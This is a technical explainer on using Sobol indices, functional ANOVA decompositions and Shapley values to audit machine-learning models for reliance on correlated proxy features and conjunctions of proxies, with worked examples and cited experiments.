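*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) examines how the effect of one chosen feature varies from case to case. If a feature doesn't interact with any others, changing it by a given amount from the same starting value always has the same effect. SAILS fits an additive model that predicts this effect from the other features, then tests which of them contribute. This detects only pairwise interactions, but the paper suggests checking how well the additive model fits, since a poor fit may indicate higher-order interactions.

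The check would be useful for both kinds of rule. In a three-way AND, switching on the first proxy adds a point only if the applicant has both others, so its effect is an AND of those two features. With fair coin flips, an additive model explains two thirds of the variance of that effect. That is enough to identify both partners, and the unexplained third is large enough to notice. Under three-way parity, the effect is an exclusive-or, and an additive model explains none of it. The auditor would then know that the proxy interacts with something, but would need another method to find its partners. Heiß and colleagues also warn that SAILS is limited when features are strongly correlated.

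## What do the indices mean when proxies and intended cues are correlated?

A model usually learns a proxy because the proxy is correlated with the label or with an intended cue. Sobol indices require independent inputs, a requirement that fails in the cases an auditor most needs to check. An auditor who computes the indices on real applicants anyway can find a large effect for a feature the model never uses, or an interaction in a model that has none.

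### Two coins that usually agree

Suppose C is an intended cue and P is a proxy. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and they agree for 95% of applicants, so their correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. One model uses only C and outputs its value, and another does the same with P.

For the model that outputs C, the average output among applicants with P = 1 is 0.9, because 95% of them have C = 1 and 5% have C = −1. Among applicants with P = −1, it is −0.9. The conditional expectation is therefore 0.9P, which has a variance of 0.81. The output has a variance of 1, so the proxy P has a closed index of 0.81 even though the model doesn't use it.

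| | Model outputs C | Model outputs P |
|---|---|---|
| Closed index of C, real applicants | 1 | 0.81 |
| Closed index of P, real applicants | 0.81 | 1 |
| Share left to C after learning P | 0.19 | 0 |
| Share left to P after learning C | 0 | 0.19 |
| Index of C, features drawn independently | 1 | 0 |
| Index of P, features drawn independently | 0 | 1 |

The closed indices of the two features add up to 1.81, so they can't be shares of one total. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) add in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that the decomposition is no longer unique when inputs are dependent.

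When inputs are independent, the total index of P equals the share of output variance left to P once C is known. Here that share is only 0.19, even though the model uses nothing but P. It would be about 0.04 if C and P agreed in 99% of applicants, and zero if they always agreed. The share therefore reveals less the more closely a proxy tracks the intended cue. A clearly positive value is still good evidence of reliance on the proxy, because it means that the output varies with the proxy among real applicants who have the same intended cue, but a value near zero shows very little.

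Correlation can also hide a feature that the model uses. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) gives an example with two yes-or-no features that agree 80% of the time. The function works out to 5x₁ − 3x₂, so switching on the second feature always lowers the output by 3. But cases with the second feature usually have the first one too, which raises the output by 5. The average output is 1 with or without the second feature, so that feature's closed index is zero.

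The indices can show a conjunction of proxies even when the model uses no proxies. Suppose P1 and P2 are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and C matches "P1 AND P2" in 95% of applicants. The model outputs C. On real applicants, the proxy pair has a closed index of 76%, split equally between P1 alone, P2 alone and their interaction. An AND rule produces the same equal split, but here it comes from how C relates to the proxies in the data. If the auditor draws all three features independently, both proxies have an index of zero.

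### An interaction that the model does not have

The textbook formula for the components breaks down even with two features. For the model f = C, the mean is 0, the component of C is C itself, and the component of P is 0.9P. The pair's component is whatever remains:

f_CP = C − C − 0.9P = −0.9P

This component depends on P alone, so it isn't an interaction. It only cancels the effect that the formula wrongly assigned to P. Taking its variance as the pair's Sobol index gives 0.81, while the alternating sum of closed indices gives 1 − 1 − 0.81 = −0.81. The two calculations agree when inputs are independent, but here both are wrong because the correct answer is zero.

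Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same effect for any linear model of two correlated, normally distributed features, with a false interaction proportional to the features' covariance. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, give the example f = x₁ + x₂, where x₂ equals x₁ plus independent noise. The formula assigns 2x₁ to the first feature instead of x₁, because knowing x₁ also changes the expected value of x₂. Generalized functional ANOVA, an extension to dependent inputs, removes the false interaction in f = C.

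### Three ways to remove a feature

The index of a set of features depends on how the auditor averages out the other features. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three methods, each of which takes more account of how the features are distributed than the one before.

| Removal | How the auditor fills in the removed features | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Sets them to fixed reference values | How does the output differ from that of a reference applicant? |
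| Marginal | Draws them from the data regardless of the retained features | How does the output respond, on average, when someone sets the retained features? |
| Conditional | Draws them from the data given the retained features | What output should someone expect who knows only the retained features? |

Suppose the auditor of f = C keeps P = 1 and removes C. Replacing C with a baseline of −1 gives an output of −1. The average output is 0 under marginal removal and 0.9 under conditional removal. Only conditional removal makes the average output depend on P.

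In a test by Fumagalli and colleagues, a linear model with interaction terms used three of four normally distributed features. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, the unused feature had as large a conditional effect on its own as each of the other three. But each feature's effect was small when the other three were already known, because those three contained most of the same information. The baseline explanations didn't change with the correlation.

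Marginal removal gives the right answer for f = C, but it can still produce false interactions because it draws the removed features jointly, which keeps them correlated with each other. Iwasawa and Matsumori consider a product x₁x₂x₃ of features with mean zero, in which x₁ and x₂ are positively correlated. If the auditor retains only x₃, the average of x₁x₂ is positive, so x₃ has an effect of its own. If the auditor retains x₁ and x₃, x₂ averages to zero and so does the output. The formula then subtracts the effect of x₃ from zero, which gives a false interaction of −x₃ between x₁ and x₃. Drawing each feature independently, from a product distribution, avoids this. Iwasawa and Matsumori instead correct the formula so that it subtracts averages of the function obtained by retaining the pair.

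The indices also depend on which applicants the variance covers. Under marginal removal, the additive model C + P has no interaction component. But if the auditor computes variances over real applicants, the variance is 3.8 for both features together and 1 for each alone. Subtracting the two individual variances from the joint variance leaves 1.8, or 47% of the total, which comes entirely from the correlation. With a correlation of −0.9, the remainder would be negative. Fumagalli and colleagues found a negative value for latitude and longitude in a model of Californian house prices, and interpreted it as redundancy. But the coordinates are strongly negatively correlated because the state runs from northwest to southeast, so an additive model could also produce a negative value.

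### The case for marginal removal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal removal with a causal argument. It distinguishes the features of a real object from the values entered into the model. An applicant's real postcode may be related to their education, but typing a different postcode into the model does not change the education field. The inputs cause the model's output, regardless of the causal relations in the real world. To measure an input's effect, one should therefore set its value and leave the distribution of the other inputs unchanged.

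They illustrate conditional removal with a model that uses one yes-or-no feature and ignores an exact copy of it. The copy still receives a nonzero SHAP score. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and that researchers should avoid it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP scores gave importance to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, while marginal scores gave it none.

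In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, then set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test favours marginal removal by construction, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in the log-odds from setting that feature to its average.

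*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on interactions. In a synthetic test with correlated features and a known interacting pair, marginal sampling identified the pair more accurately than conditional sampling. On real datasets, the choice of sampling changed the feature rankings moderately. The rank correlation between the two methods was about 0.8 for insurance data, but only 0.47 to 0.58 for California housing. The paper keeps marginal sampling as its default and recommends reporting results from both methods when features are strongly correlated.

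### Inputs that could not exist

The main objection to marginal removal is that it creates cases unlike any the model has seen. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. In the milder example of the two coins, the coins disagree for 5% of real applicants but for half of the applicants an auditor creates by drawing each coin separately.

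When an input combines feature values that rarely occur together in the training data, the model's output may reflect little that it learned. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) demonstrates this with two strongly correlated features. The training data lie along the diagonal of a square, but shuffling one feature spreads the test points over the whole square. Random forests and neural networks then have to extrapolate, which makes correlated features look more important than they are.

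Extrapolation is a particular problem for interaction indices. Suppose C and P always agreed in the training data. Models that output C, "C AND P" and "C OR P" would then fit the data equally well. If the auditor draws the features independently, with each present half the time, the first model has no interaction, while interaction accounts for a third of the variance of the other two. That interaction is a real property of those functions and would matter if C and P ever disagreed, but it need not have affected any past decision.

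Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often this leads to wrong explanations. They generated cases with 20 noisy readings of one hidden yes-or-no value. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five readings showed the opposite value. A detector found the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should rank those five readings highest. Marginal SHAP scores failed to do so for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional scores were wrong far less often. Marginal removal mixes readings from different cases, which creates new outliers that the detector reacts to.

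Frye and colleagues also point out that a developer could make a sensitive feature appear unimportant by changing the model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. This is possible because marginal scores depend partly on inputs that never occur, so two models that agree on all realistic inputs can have different scores.

It is hard to tell how much extrapolation has inflated an index. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for this inflation and also compares a feature's importance under free and conditional shuffling. In its simulations, correlated features had much higher scores under free shuffling, which it attributes to extrapolation. But a large gap doesn't prove inflation. Borgonovo and colleagues define one total index that redraws a feature freely and another that redraws it given the other features. For the model that outputs P, these are 1 and 0.19, even though the model follows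 its simple rule everywhere. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that conditional shuffling can substantially underestimate the importance of correlated features.

Conditional removal is also hard with many features, because the auditor needs several real cases with nearly the same values of the retained features. The auditor may have to accept matches so loose that they produce unrealistic combinations again. For continuous features, Borgonovo and colleagues propose converting each one to a normal scale, predicting it from the others, and shuffling only the prediction errors. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the data, meaning that the converted features are jointly normal.

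Sometimes the auditor can avoid the problem by choosing different inputs. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) used alterations to images as the inputs instead of pixels, so they could control the settings of each alteration and draw them independently. This works for proxies that the auditor can add or remove, such as a watermark, but an auditor who changes an applicant's work history has to ask whether the result is realistic.

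### What conditional removal can detect

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but its marginal SHAP score for sex was zero. The conditional scores for the two models were similar.

Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal scores can hide a dependence on sex. The marginal score of zero is correct for the sex field, since changing that field no longer affects the output. But an auditor would be wrong to infer that predictions are unrelated to sex, because other fields contain much of the same information. Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional scores to detect reliance on a sensitive feature that developers have left out, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could find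 its substitutes too.

Conditional removal is also useful when the model is only a way to study the data. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread importance over the whole group. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) similarly recommends conditional scores for finding which features carry information about the prediction, and notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for tree-based models, use marginal removal by default.

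Chen and colleagues conclude that neither method is right in general, but an audit for spurious conjunctions has to distinguish a model that uses C from one that uses P. If C and P always agree in the data, the two models give the same output for every case that occurs, so their conditional indices are identical. Marginal removal can separate the models, but only by querying them on cases that never occur.

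### Four indices for each feature

Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, give each feature four indices, so that an auditor can distinguish the effects of correlation from those of interaction. Their method, adapted from earlier work in engineering, rewrites the correlated features as a function of independent random numbers, generating each feature in turn given those before it. The random number for the feature under study includes everything the feature shares with the others if it is generated first, but only what the others leave undetermined if it is generated last. Calculating a first-order index and a total index for each of these two positions gives the four indices.

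| Index of a feature | Includes effects of correlation | Includes interactions |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Yes | No |
| Total | Yes | Yes |
| Independent first-order | No | No |
| Independent total | No | Yes |

On real data, the first-order index is the closed index, which was 0.81 for the unused proxy. The independent total index is the share of output variance that a feature still explains once all the others are known, which was 0.19 for the used feature. A gap between an ordinary index and its independent version indicates that the feature acts through its correlation with other features, which Bénesse and colleagues call a "bouncing effect". A gap between a first-order index and the matching total index is meant to indicate interaction between features.

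They use college admissions to illustrate the bouncing effect. Men and women may apply to different departments, and some departments are more competitive. If admission depends only on department and test score, gender still has a positive first-order index, but its independent total index is zero. The independent total index would be positive if the college also treated men and women differently within a department.

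The indices correspond to existing definitions of fairness. For yes-or-no decisions, a first-order index of zero means that every group has the same acceptance rate, which is called statistical parity. Bénesse and colleagues match the total index to the rule against treating people differently because of a sensitive feature. But the formula they give is the variance that remains when the other features are fixed, which is the independent total index. The distinction matters for a model that outputs C, because P, which the model doesn't use, has a positive total index but an independent total index of zero.

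The rewriting assumes continuous features. For binary features, two of the indices become ambiguous because the auditor can generate C from P in more than one way. If a random number decides whether C and P agree, the total index of P is 1 for the model that outputs C. The random number could instead work as a percentile, where the top 5% always give C = 1, the bottom 5% always give C = −1, and the rest set C equal to P. The total index is then 0.9. Both values exceed the first-order index of 0.81 and so suggest an interaction, although the model only outputs C. For binary proxies, only the first-order and independent total indices are safe to use.

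### Groups of sensitive features

All four indices extend to groups of features. Bénesse and colleagues call a model intersectionally fair if the index of the whole group of sensitive features is zero. Their example is the product S₁S₂ of two independent sensitive features. If each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the product is a parity rule and, like the classifier in the example by Kearns and colleagues, satisfies statistical parity for each feature but depends entirely on their combination.

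They also state that if the total index of S₁ is zero, the model is intersectionally fair for every group that includes S₁. This holds for interactions, because a feature with no effect can't be part of one, but not for their definition, which uses the index of the whole group. For example, if a model outputs S₂ and S₁ is independent of S₂, the total index of S₁ is zero but the index of the pair is 1. An auditor therefore can't rule out reliance on a group of proxies by showing that one of them has no effect.

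### What the experiments measured

Bénesse and colleagues tested their estimates on three linear models with a sensitive feature S and another feature X, both normally distributed.

| Model and correlation of X and S | Feature | First-order | Total | Independent first-order | Independent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X, correlation 0.5 | X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | S | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
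| 0.7X + 0.3S, correlation 0.5 | X | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| | S | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.7X + 0.3S, no correlation | X | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| | S | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The first model doesn't use S, and the independent indices correctly show this. In the second model, S has a first-order index of about one half, but most of that comes from its correlation with X. When X and S are uncorrelated, all four indices should agree for each variable, at 0.84 for X and 0.16 for S, and the estimates are close. None of the models contains an interaction, so these tests show that the method can separate direct effects from effects due to correlation, but not that it can find a conjunction.

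For real data, Bénesse and colleagues switched to Cramér–von Mises indices. To compute each one, they find the Sobol index for the event that the output is below some threshold, then average over all thresholds. The indices therefore reflect changes in the output's whole distribution, not just its mean. Each feature has an ordinary index, which corresponds to the first-order Sobol index, and an independent one, which corresponds to the independent total Sobol index.

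Bénesse and colleagues applied both indices to a boosted-tree model that used census records of 48,842 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Capital gains, education, age and occupation had the most direct influence. Age had the largest gap between its two indices because it correlates with most other features, such as education and marital status. Sex also had a substantial gap, which they take as the reason deleting that column doesn't make the model fair.

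The other dataset covered 7,214 defendants and their scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Every feature had an independent index of zero, from which Bénesse and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does not rely on any single variable. But features that largely duplicate each other can all have independent indices near zero, even if the algorithm uses one of them heavily. The ordinary indices were close to zero for gender and ethnicity, and higher for age and number of previous crimes. They also analysed the score's errors, by comparing it with actual reoffending over two years, and found that race had an influence on them. Both analyses measured features one at a time, so neither could show whether a combination of proxies mattered.

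## Can effects be separated when some feature combinations never occur?

When C and P are correlated, the textbook formula for functional ANOVA assigns an effect to P in a model whose output is just C, then adds a false interaction to cancel it. Generalized functional ANOVA avoids both errors. It also averages only over feature combinations that occur, so its results don't depend on the model's outputs for impossible applicants. But the data must contain enough different combinations to separate the features' effects.

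### Orthogonal to smaller sets only

With independent inputs, the components are uncorrelated. This can't hold when inputs are correlated, because the natural components of a model like C + P are C and P themselves. The generalized version requires only that each component be orthogonal to every function of a strict subset of its features. The component of a pair must therefore average to zero among cases that share a value of either feature. The components of C and P may be correlated, since neither {C} nor {P} contains the other. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues trace this condition to a 1994 paper by Charles Stone. Giles Hooker restated it as an optimisation problem in 2007 and gave the method its name.

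For the model f = C, the component of C is C itself, and the components of P and of the pair are zero. These meet the conditions because they add up to f, C averages to zero, and zero is orthogonal to everything. The false interaction from the textbook formula, −0.9P, breaks the orthogonality rule because it is a function of P alone.

When the answer is less obvious, the auditor has to solve for the components jointly. The average output at a given value of C includes the component of C and whatever the component of P contributes through the correlation. The same holds with the features swapped, and the pair's component drops out of both averages:

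E[f | C] = f₀ + f_C + E[f_P | C]

E[f | P] = f₀ + f_P + E[f_C | P]

For f = C, write f_C = aC and f_P = bP. The two features agree in 95% of applicants, so the average of P given C is 0.9C, and the equations become

a + 0.9b = 1

0.9a + b = 0.9

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0. The textbook formula leaves out the other feature's contribution in each equation, so it gives b = 0.9. For continuous features, *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) solves the equations by updating the two components in turn until they stop changing.

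More generally, whenever the decomposition is unique, a feature that the model ignores has no component and appears in no interaction. This resolves the earlier example in which C matched "P1 AND P2" for 95% of applicants. A model that outputs C has no proxy components, although the proxy pair had a closed index of 76%. A model that outputs "P1 AND P2" has components for the proxies and none for C. Iwasawa and Matsumori state that the generalized version does not guarantee the right components for x₁ + x₂ either. However, the two terms satisfy every condition once centred, so the method must return them when the decomposition is unique.

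### Shares of variance that can be negative

Because some components are correlated, their variances no longer add up to the variance of the output. Chastaing and colleagues define the generalized index of a set of features as the variance of its component plus its covariances with the other components, divided by the total variance, so the indices sum to 1. For C + P, this splits the effect of the correlation equally, and each feature has an index of 50%.

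An index that includes covariances can be negative. For the model C − 0.5P, the index of C is 157% and the index of P is −57%. An index can also be zero for a feature the model uses heavily. In C − 0.9P, the component of P has a variance of 0.81, but its covariance with the component of C is −0.81, so the index of P is zero. If the features were independent, it would be 45%. An auditor should therefore report the variance and covariance parts separately, and treat a large component as evidence of reliance even if its index is small. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) warns that the way an analyst splits an index can affect the conclusions.

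Chastaing and colleagues tested their generalized Sobol indices on X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂ with correlated inputs, using 50 samples of 1,000 cases each. The ordinary indices for X₁, X₂ and their interaction were estimated at 0.64, 0.65 and 0.41, which add up to 1.7, while the generalized ones were 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17, which add up to 1. About a third of each generalized single-feature index came from covariance. The interaction estimate of 0.17 was below their theoretical value of 0.22, which they attribute to computing the interaction by subtraction. Another likely reason is that they calculated the theoretical value as if the whole product were interaction. When X₁ and X₂ are correlated, an extreme X₁ tends to come with an extreme X₂, so the product also has single-feature effects.

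Correlation also reduces the interaction variance of a real conjunction. Suppose a model outputs "P1 AND P2", and each proxy occurs in half of the applicants. With P1 and P2 coded as +1 for present and −1 for absent, the output is ¼(1 + P1 + P2 + P1·P2). The interaction component is ¼(P1·P2 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the proxies, and its variance is (1 − ρ²)/16.

| Share of the variance of "P1 AND P2" | Proxies agree in 50% of applicants | In 95% | In 99% |
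|---|---|---|---|
| The two single-feature components | 66.7% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Covariance between them | 0% | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| Interaction | 33.3% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

The model's rule is the same in every column. As the proxies agree more often, fewer applicants have just one of them, and only those applicants show that the model requires both. An audit with a 1% threshold could miss the interaction between two proxies that agree 99% of the time.

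### When is the decomposition unique?

Stone and Hooker assumed that the inputs fill a box, with a density that stays between two positive limits. Chastaing and colleagues relax this by requiring that, for every way of splitting the features into two groups, each combination is at least M times as likely as it would be if the groups were independent, for some fixed M above zero. If C and P are fair coins that agree 95% of the time, each disagreeing combination has a probability of 2.5%, compared with 25% under independence, so the condition holds with M = 0.1, but it fails if the coins always agree.

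Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) assume even less in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*. Their first condition implies that no group of features exactly determines a feature outside it. Their second limits how strongly groups can depend on each other. For each pair of groups, they take the largest correlation between any function of one and any function of the other, after removing what the groups share, and require the matrix of these values to be positive definite.

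Ordinary data can break even these conditions. If an analyst splits college type into one yes-or-no column per type, the other columns always determine the last one. In *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Ferrere and colleagues add that a dataset with many binary features leaves most combinations unobserved, even if all are possible. They conclude that such data has no canonical decomposition.

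### Computing it for categorical features

For years, the main obstacle was the lack of an explicit formula for dependent inputs. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere and colleagues construct one from simple building blocks. For yes-or-no features, the block for a set of features is their parity divided by the probability of their observed combination.

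The division produces the required orthogonality. Each combination in which C and P agree has a probability of 47.5%, and each in which they disagree has a probability of 2.5%. The pair's block is therefore 19 times as large, with the opposite sign, for an applicant whose C and P disagree. Among applicants with C = 1, 95% have the small value and 5% have the large one, so the block averages zero. A feature with more than two categories has several blocks, each comparing one category with the feature's last category.

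The model's output is a weighted sum of these blocks. To find the weights, the method averages the product of the output with each block, averages the product of each pair of blocks, and solves the resulting linear equations. With independent features, the equations separate into one small system for each set of features. With dependent features, the method has to solve them all together, with one unknown for each possible feature combination. This is feasible up to roughly 10,000 combinations. A dataset with 12,960 took 54 seconds on a laptop.

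Larger problems need a shortcut. If the data contain r different rows, then r suitably chosen blocks can reproduce any output on those rows. A greedy algorithm goes through the blocks from single features upwards and keeps each one that isn't a weighted sum of those already kept. In the worst case, the cost is proportional to the number of possible combinations times r², so Ferrere and colleagues usually stop early. With single-feature blocks only, they obtained these results:

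| Dataset | Features | Different rows | Model | R² of single-feature effects | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 22 | 8,124 | Boosted trees | about 1 | 0.3 s |
| Poker Hand | 10 | 25,000 | Transformer | 0.003 | 1.8 s |
| Connect-4 | 42 | 67,000 | Random forest | 0.45 | 10 s |
| Dota2 | 113 | 102,000 | Deep neural network | 0.36 | 23 s |

The transformer classified poker hands with 98% accuracy, but single-feature effects explained only 0.3% of the variance in its output. The class of a hand depends on how the cards combine, such as whether two have the same rank, so the model should rely on interactions. A large interaction share is therefore not in itself a sign that a model relies on a spurious feature combination.

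The Mushrooms result shows only that a sum of single-feature effects reproduces the model's output on 8,124 rows, out of about 10¹⁴ possible combinations of feature values. The trees could still contain a conjunction that can't be detected from these rows.

Adding interactions takes much longer. For a network that recognised handwritten digits from 784 black-or-white pixels, single pixels gave an R² of 0.54 in 10 seconds, while 10,000 blocks gave 0.86 in 15 minutes. Ferrere and colleagues made this feasible by searching for interactions only among neighbouring pixels, so the effect of combining marks in opposite corners of an image would remain in the unexplained 14% of the variance.

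They also state that the blocks satisfy the orthogonality condition when some combinations are missing, which is true for single features but can fail for larger sets. In their example of two yes-or-no features that are never both present, the pair's block averages −1 instead of zero because the missing combination would have contributed the balancing +1. This doesn't affect the single-feature results above, but an auditor who finds an interaction in incomplete data should check that it is orthogonal to the single-feature effects.

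The paper on binary features handles missing combinations differently. It fits the weights with an elastic net, a regression that penalises large weights and so picks one solution among many. That choice reflects the analyst's preference for few, small weights, which the data don't confirm. On GB1, a protein dataset with 80 binary features, single features and pairs explained 66% of the variance in the output of both a tree model and a neural network.

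### Continuous features and tree ensembles

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* extends the construction to continuous features. In the block for each set of features, it replaces the signs with polynomials and the probability of the features' combination with their density. Ferrere and colleagues prove that if the joint density of all the features stays between two positive limits on a box, every function has exactly one set of weights, and small changes in the function cause only small changes in the weights.

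Their estimator fits the densities and the weights to a sample of inputs and outputs. It uses only single features and, for some models, pairs, so it cannot measure three-way interactions. On six datasets, with boosted trees, neural networks and two kinds of additive model, it explained 85% to 100% of the variance in the output. They offer it as a proof of concept and don't analyse how errors in the estimated densities affect the components. Such errors are a particular concern for rare combinations, where the method divides by a small number.

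*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) uses the structure of tree models instead of polynomials. A decision tree gives a constant output within each region defined by its splits. For each tree, TreeHFD uses the split points of every feature to divide the input space into a grid, and gives every component a constant value in each cell. It chooses these values by least squares, penalizing both failure to reproduce the tree's output and violations of orthogonality. It then adds up the results for all the trees. Running time grows linearly with the number of cases but exponentially with tree depth.

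On nine datasets, TreeHFD's components for single features and pairs left 0.1% to 3% of the variance of the boosted-tree models unexplained. The correlation between an interaction and its single-feature effects never exceeded 0.07 with TreeHFD, but reached 0.9 with a decomposition based on TreeSHAP, which therefore mixed interactions with single-feature effects. In a simulation with six features and correlations of 0.5, TreeHFD estimated the two true interactions with an average squared error of 0.04, while TreeSHAP's errors were 0.35 and 0.27.

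TreeHFD considers only sets of features that occur together along a path in a tree, and by default only pairs. An auditor looking for a conjunction of three proxies needs to raise this limit. Some cells of the grid may contain no data. TreeHFD gives each of these the value of a neighbouring cell, so its components for combinations that never occur are guesses. According to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), recovering the true relationship in the data requires accurate trees and an input distribution that does not vary too much within a cell.

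### Features that always agree

If C and P agree in every case, the two equations for f = C both become a + b = 1, so crediting C, crediting P and splitting the credit equally are all valid. If they agree in 99% of cases, the solution is unique, but C and P differ for only about ten applicants in a sample of 1,000, so the estimates may be unreliable.

Ferrere and colleagues tested a model that outputs the sign of X₁ − X₂ + 0.5X₃ on synthetic data where X₃ always equals X₂. The greedy algorithm reaches X₂ first, after which X₃ adds no information, so it assigns X₃ no effect. Ferrere and colleagues present this as the expected result, since on these data the output is a function of X₁ and X₂ alone. But the formula does use X₃, which would have a total Sobol index of 17% if an auditor drew the three features independently.

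A missing combination can also hide an interaction completely. Suppose no applicant has both P1 and P2. Then P1 + P2, "P1 OR P2" and "P1 XOR P2" give the same output for every applicant. Under the conditions of Il Idrissi and colleagues, the decomposition is unique, and it contains no interaction for any of the three models. If P1 and P2 were independent and each occurred in half of applicants, the interaction's share of the variance would be 0%, 33% and 100%, respectively. If every applicant with P1 also has P2, the rule "P1 AND P2" gives the same output as P1 alone.

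This follows from the orthogonality condition, which assigns to smaller sets of features everything that they can reproduce. Bénard calls this the reluctance principle and values it because it keeps explanations simple. But when some feature combinations never occur, smaller sets may be able to reproduce a true interaction completely, which is impossible when all combinations occur. The condition then assigns the whole interaction to the smaller sets, and it disappears from the results.

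Suppose that no applicant has exactly two of the three proxies. Then P1·P2, P1·P3 and P2·P3 each equal the conjunction P1·P2·P3 for every applicant. The greedy algorithm would report only the interaction between P1 and P2, because that pair comes first in its list. If the analyst reordered the columns, a different pair would appear. An auditor who took the result literally would conclude that P3 is not part of the conjunction.

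More data of the same kind would not help, because all four rules make identical predictions on it. An auditor who can query the model can settle the question by testing it on three invented applicants, each with a different two of the proxies. If the model uses the full conjunction, none of the three gets the extra point, while under each of the other rules exactly one does.

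## How do Shapley values and Shapley interactions relate to Sobol indices?

The popular SHAP scores rely on Shapley values. When features are independent, Shapley values and Sobol indices both come from the functional ANOVA components. Sobol indices keep the components of different feature sets separate, while Shapley values divide each interaction among its features. This makes Shapley values easier to read, but they no longer show which effects came from a conjunction.

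### Games, dividends and shares

A cooperative game consists of some players and a payoff v(T) for every coalition T of them. Suppose three players earn one point if all three take part and nothing otherwise. The dividend of a coalition is the value it adds beyond what its smaller coalitions account for:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

In this game the full coalition has a dividend of 1 and every smaller coalition has a dividend of 0.

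In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share the total payoff among individuals. The players join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount by which the payoff rises on joining. The Shapley value is a player's average receipt over all orders. In the example, the last player to arrive always gets the whole point, and each player is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Splitting every dividend equally among its members gives the same answer:

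φ(i) = Σ m(S)/|S|, summed over every S that contains i

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms listed in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019). The axioms require that the shares add up to the total payoff, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each.

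To explain one applicant's score, we treat the features as players. The payoff of a set of features T is the average score when the features in T keep the applicant's values and the others vary. The dividend formula is then the same alternating sum that defines the functional ANOVA components. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the dividend of each set is therefore its component evaluated at that applicant.

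When every feature is a fair coin flip, an applicant who failed the skills test but has all three proxies gets a hiring score C + P1·P2·P3 of 1, which is 0.375 above the mean. The test's component is −0.5, and each of the seven sets of proxies has a component of 0.125. Each proxy's Shapley value is its own component plus half of each of its two pair components and a third of the triple's, which comes to 0.29. An applicant with only the first two proxies gets no extra point, yet those two proxies each have a Shapley value of +0.08 and the missing one has −0.29. The first two values are positive because Shapley values average over other applicants, including those for whom these proxies complete the set.

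A feature's Shapley value can have the opposite sign from the feature's own component. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative effect alone and a positive Shapley value, because it had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

### Shapley effects

The same construction works for variance. Let the payoff of T be the variance of E[f | X_T], which is the closed index of T before division by the total variance. For independent inputs, the dividend of S is then the variance of its component, or the Sobol index of S multiplied by the total variance. Art Owen used this game in 2014 to define what researchers now call the Shapley effect:

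Sh(i) = Σ Sob(S)/|S|, summed over every S that contains i

A feature's first-order index leaves out every interaction that involves the feature, and its total index counts each one in full. Its Shapley effect splits each interaction equally among the features involved, so it lies between the other two, as *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* notes. In the hiring score, each proxy has a first-order index of 4.3%, a Shapley effect of 10.1% and a total index of 17.4%.

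Cho and Joseph (2026) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that Shapley effects are attractive in practice because they always add up to exactly 1. When a model has interactions, the first-order indices of its features add up to less than 1 and the total indices to more than 1.

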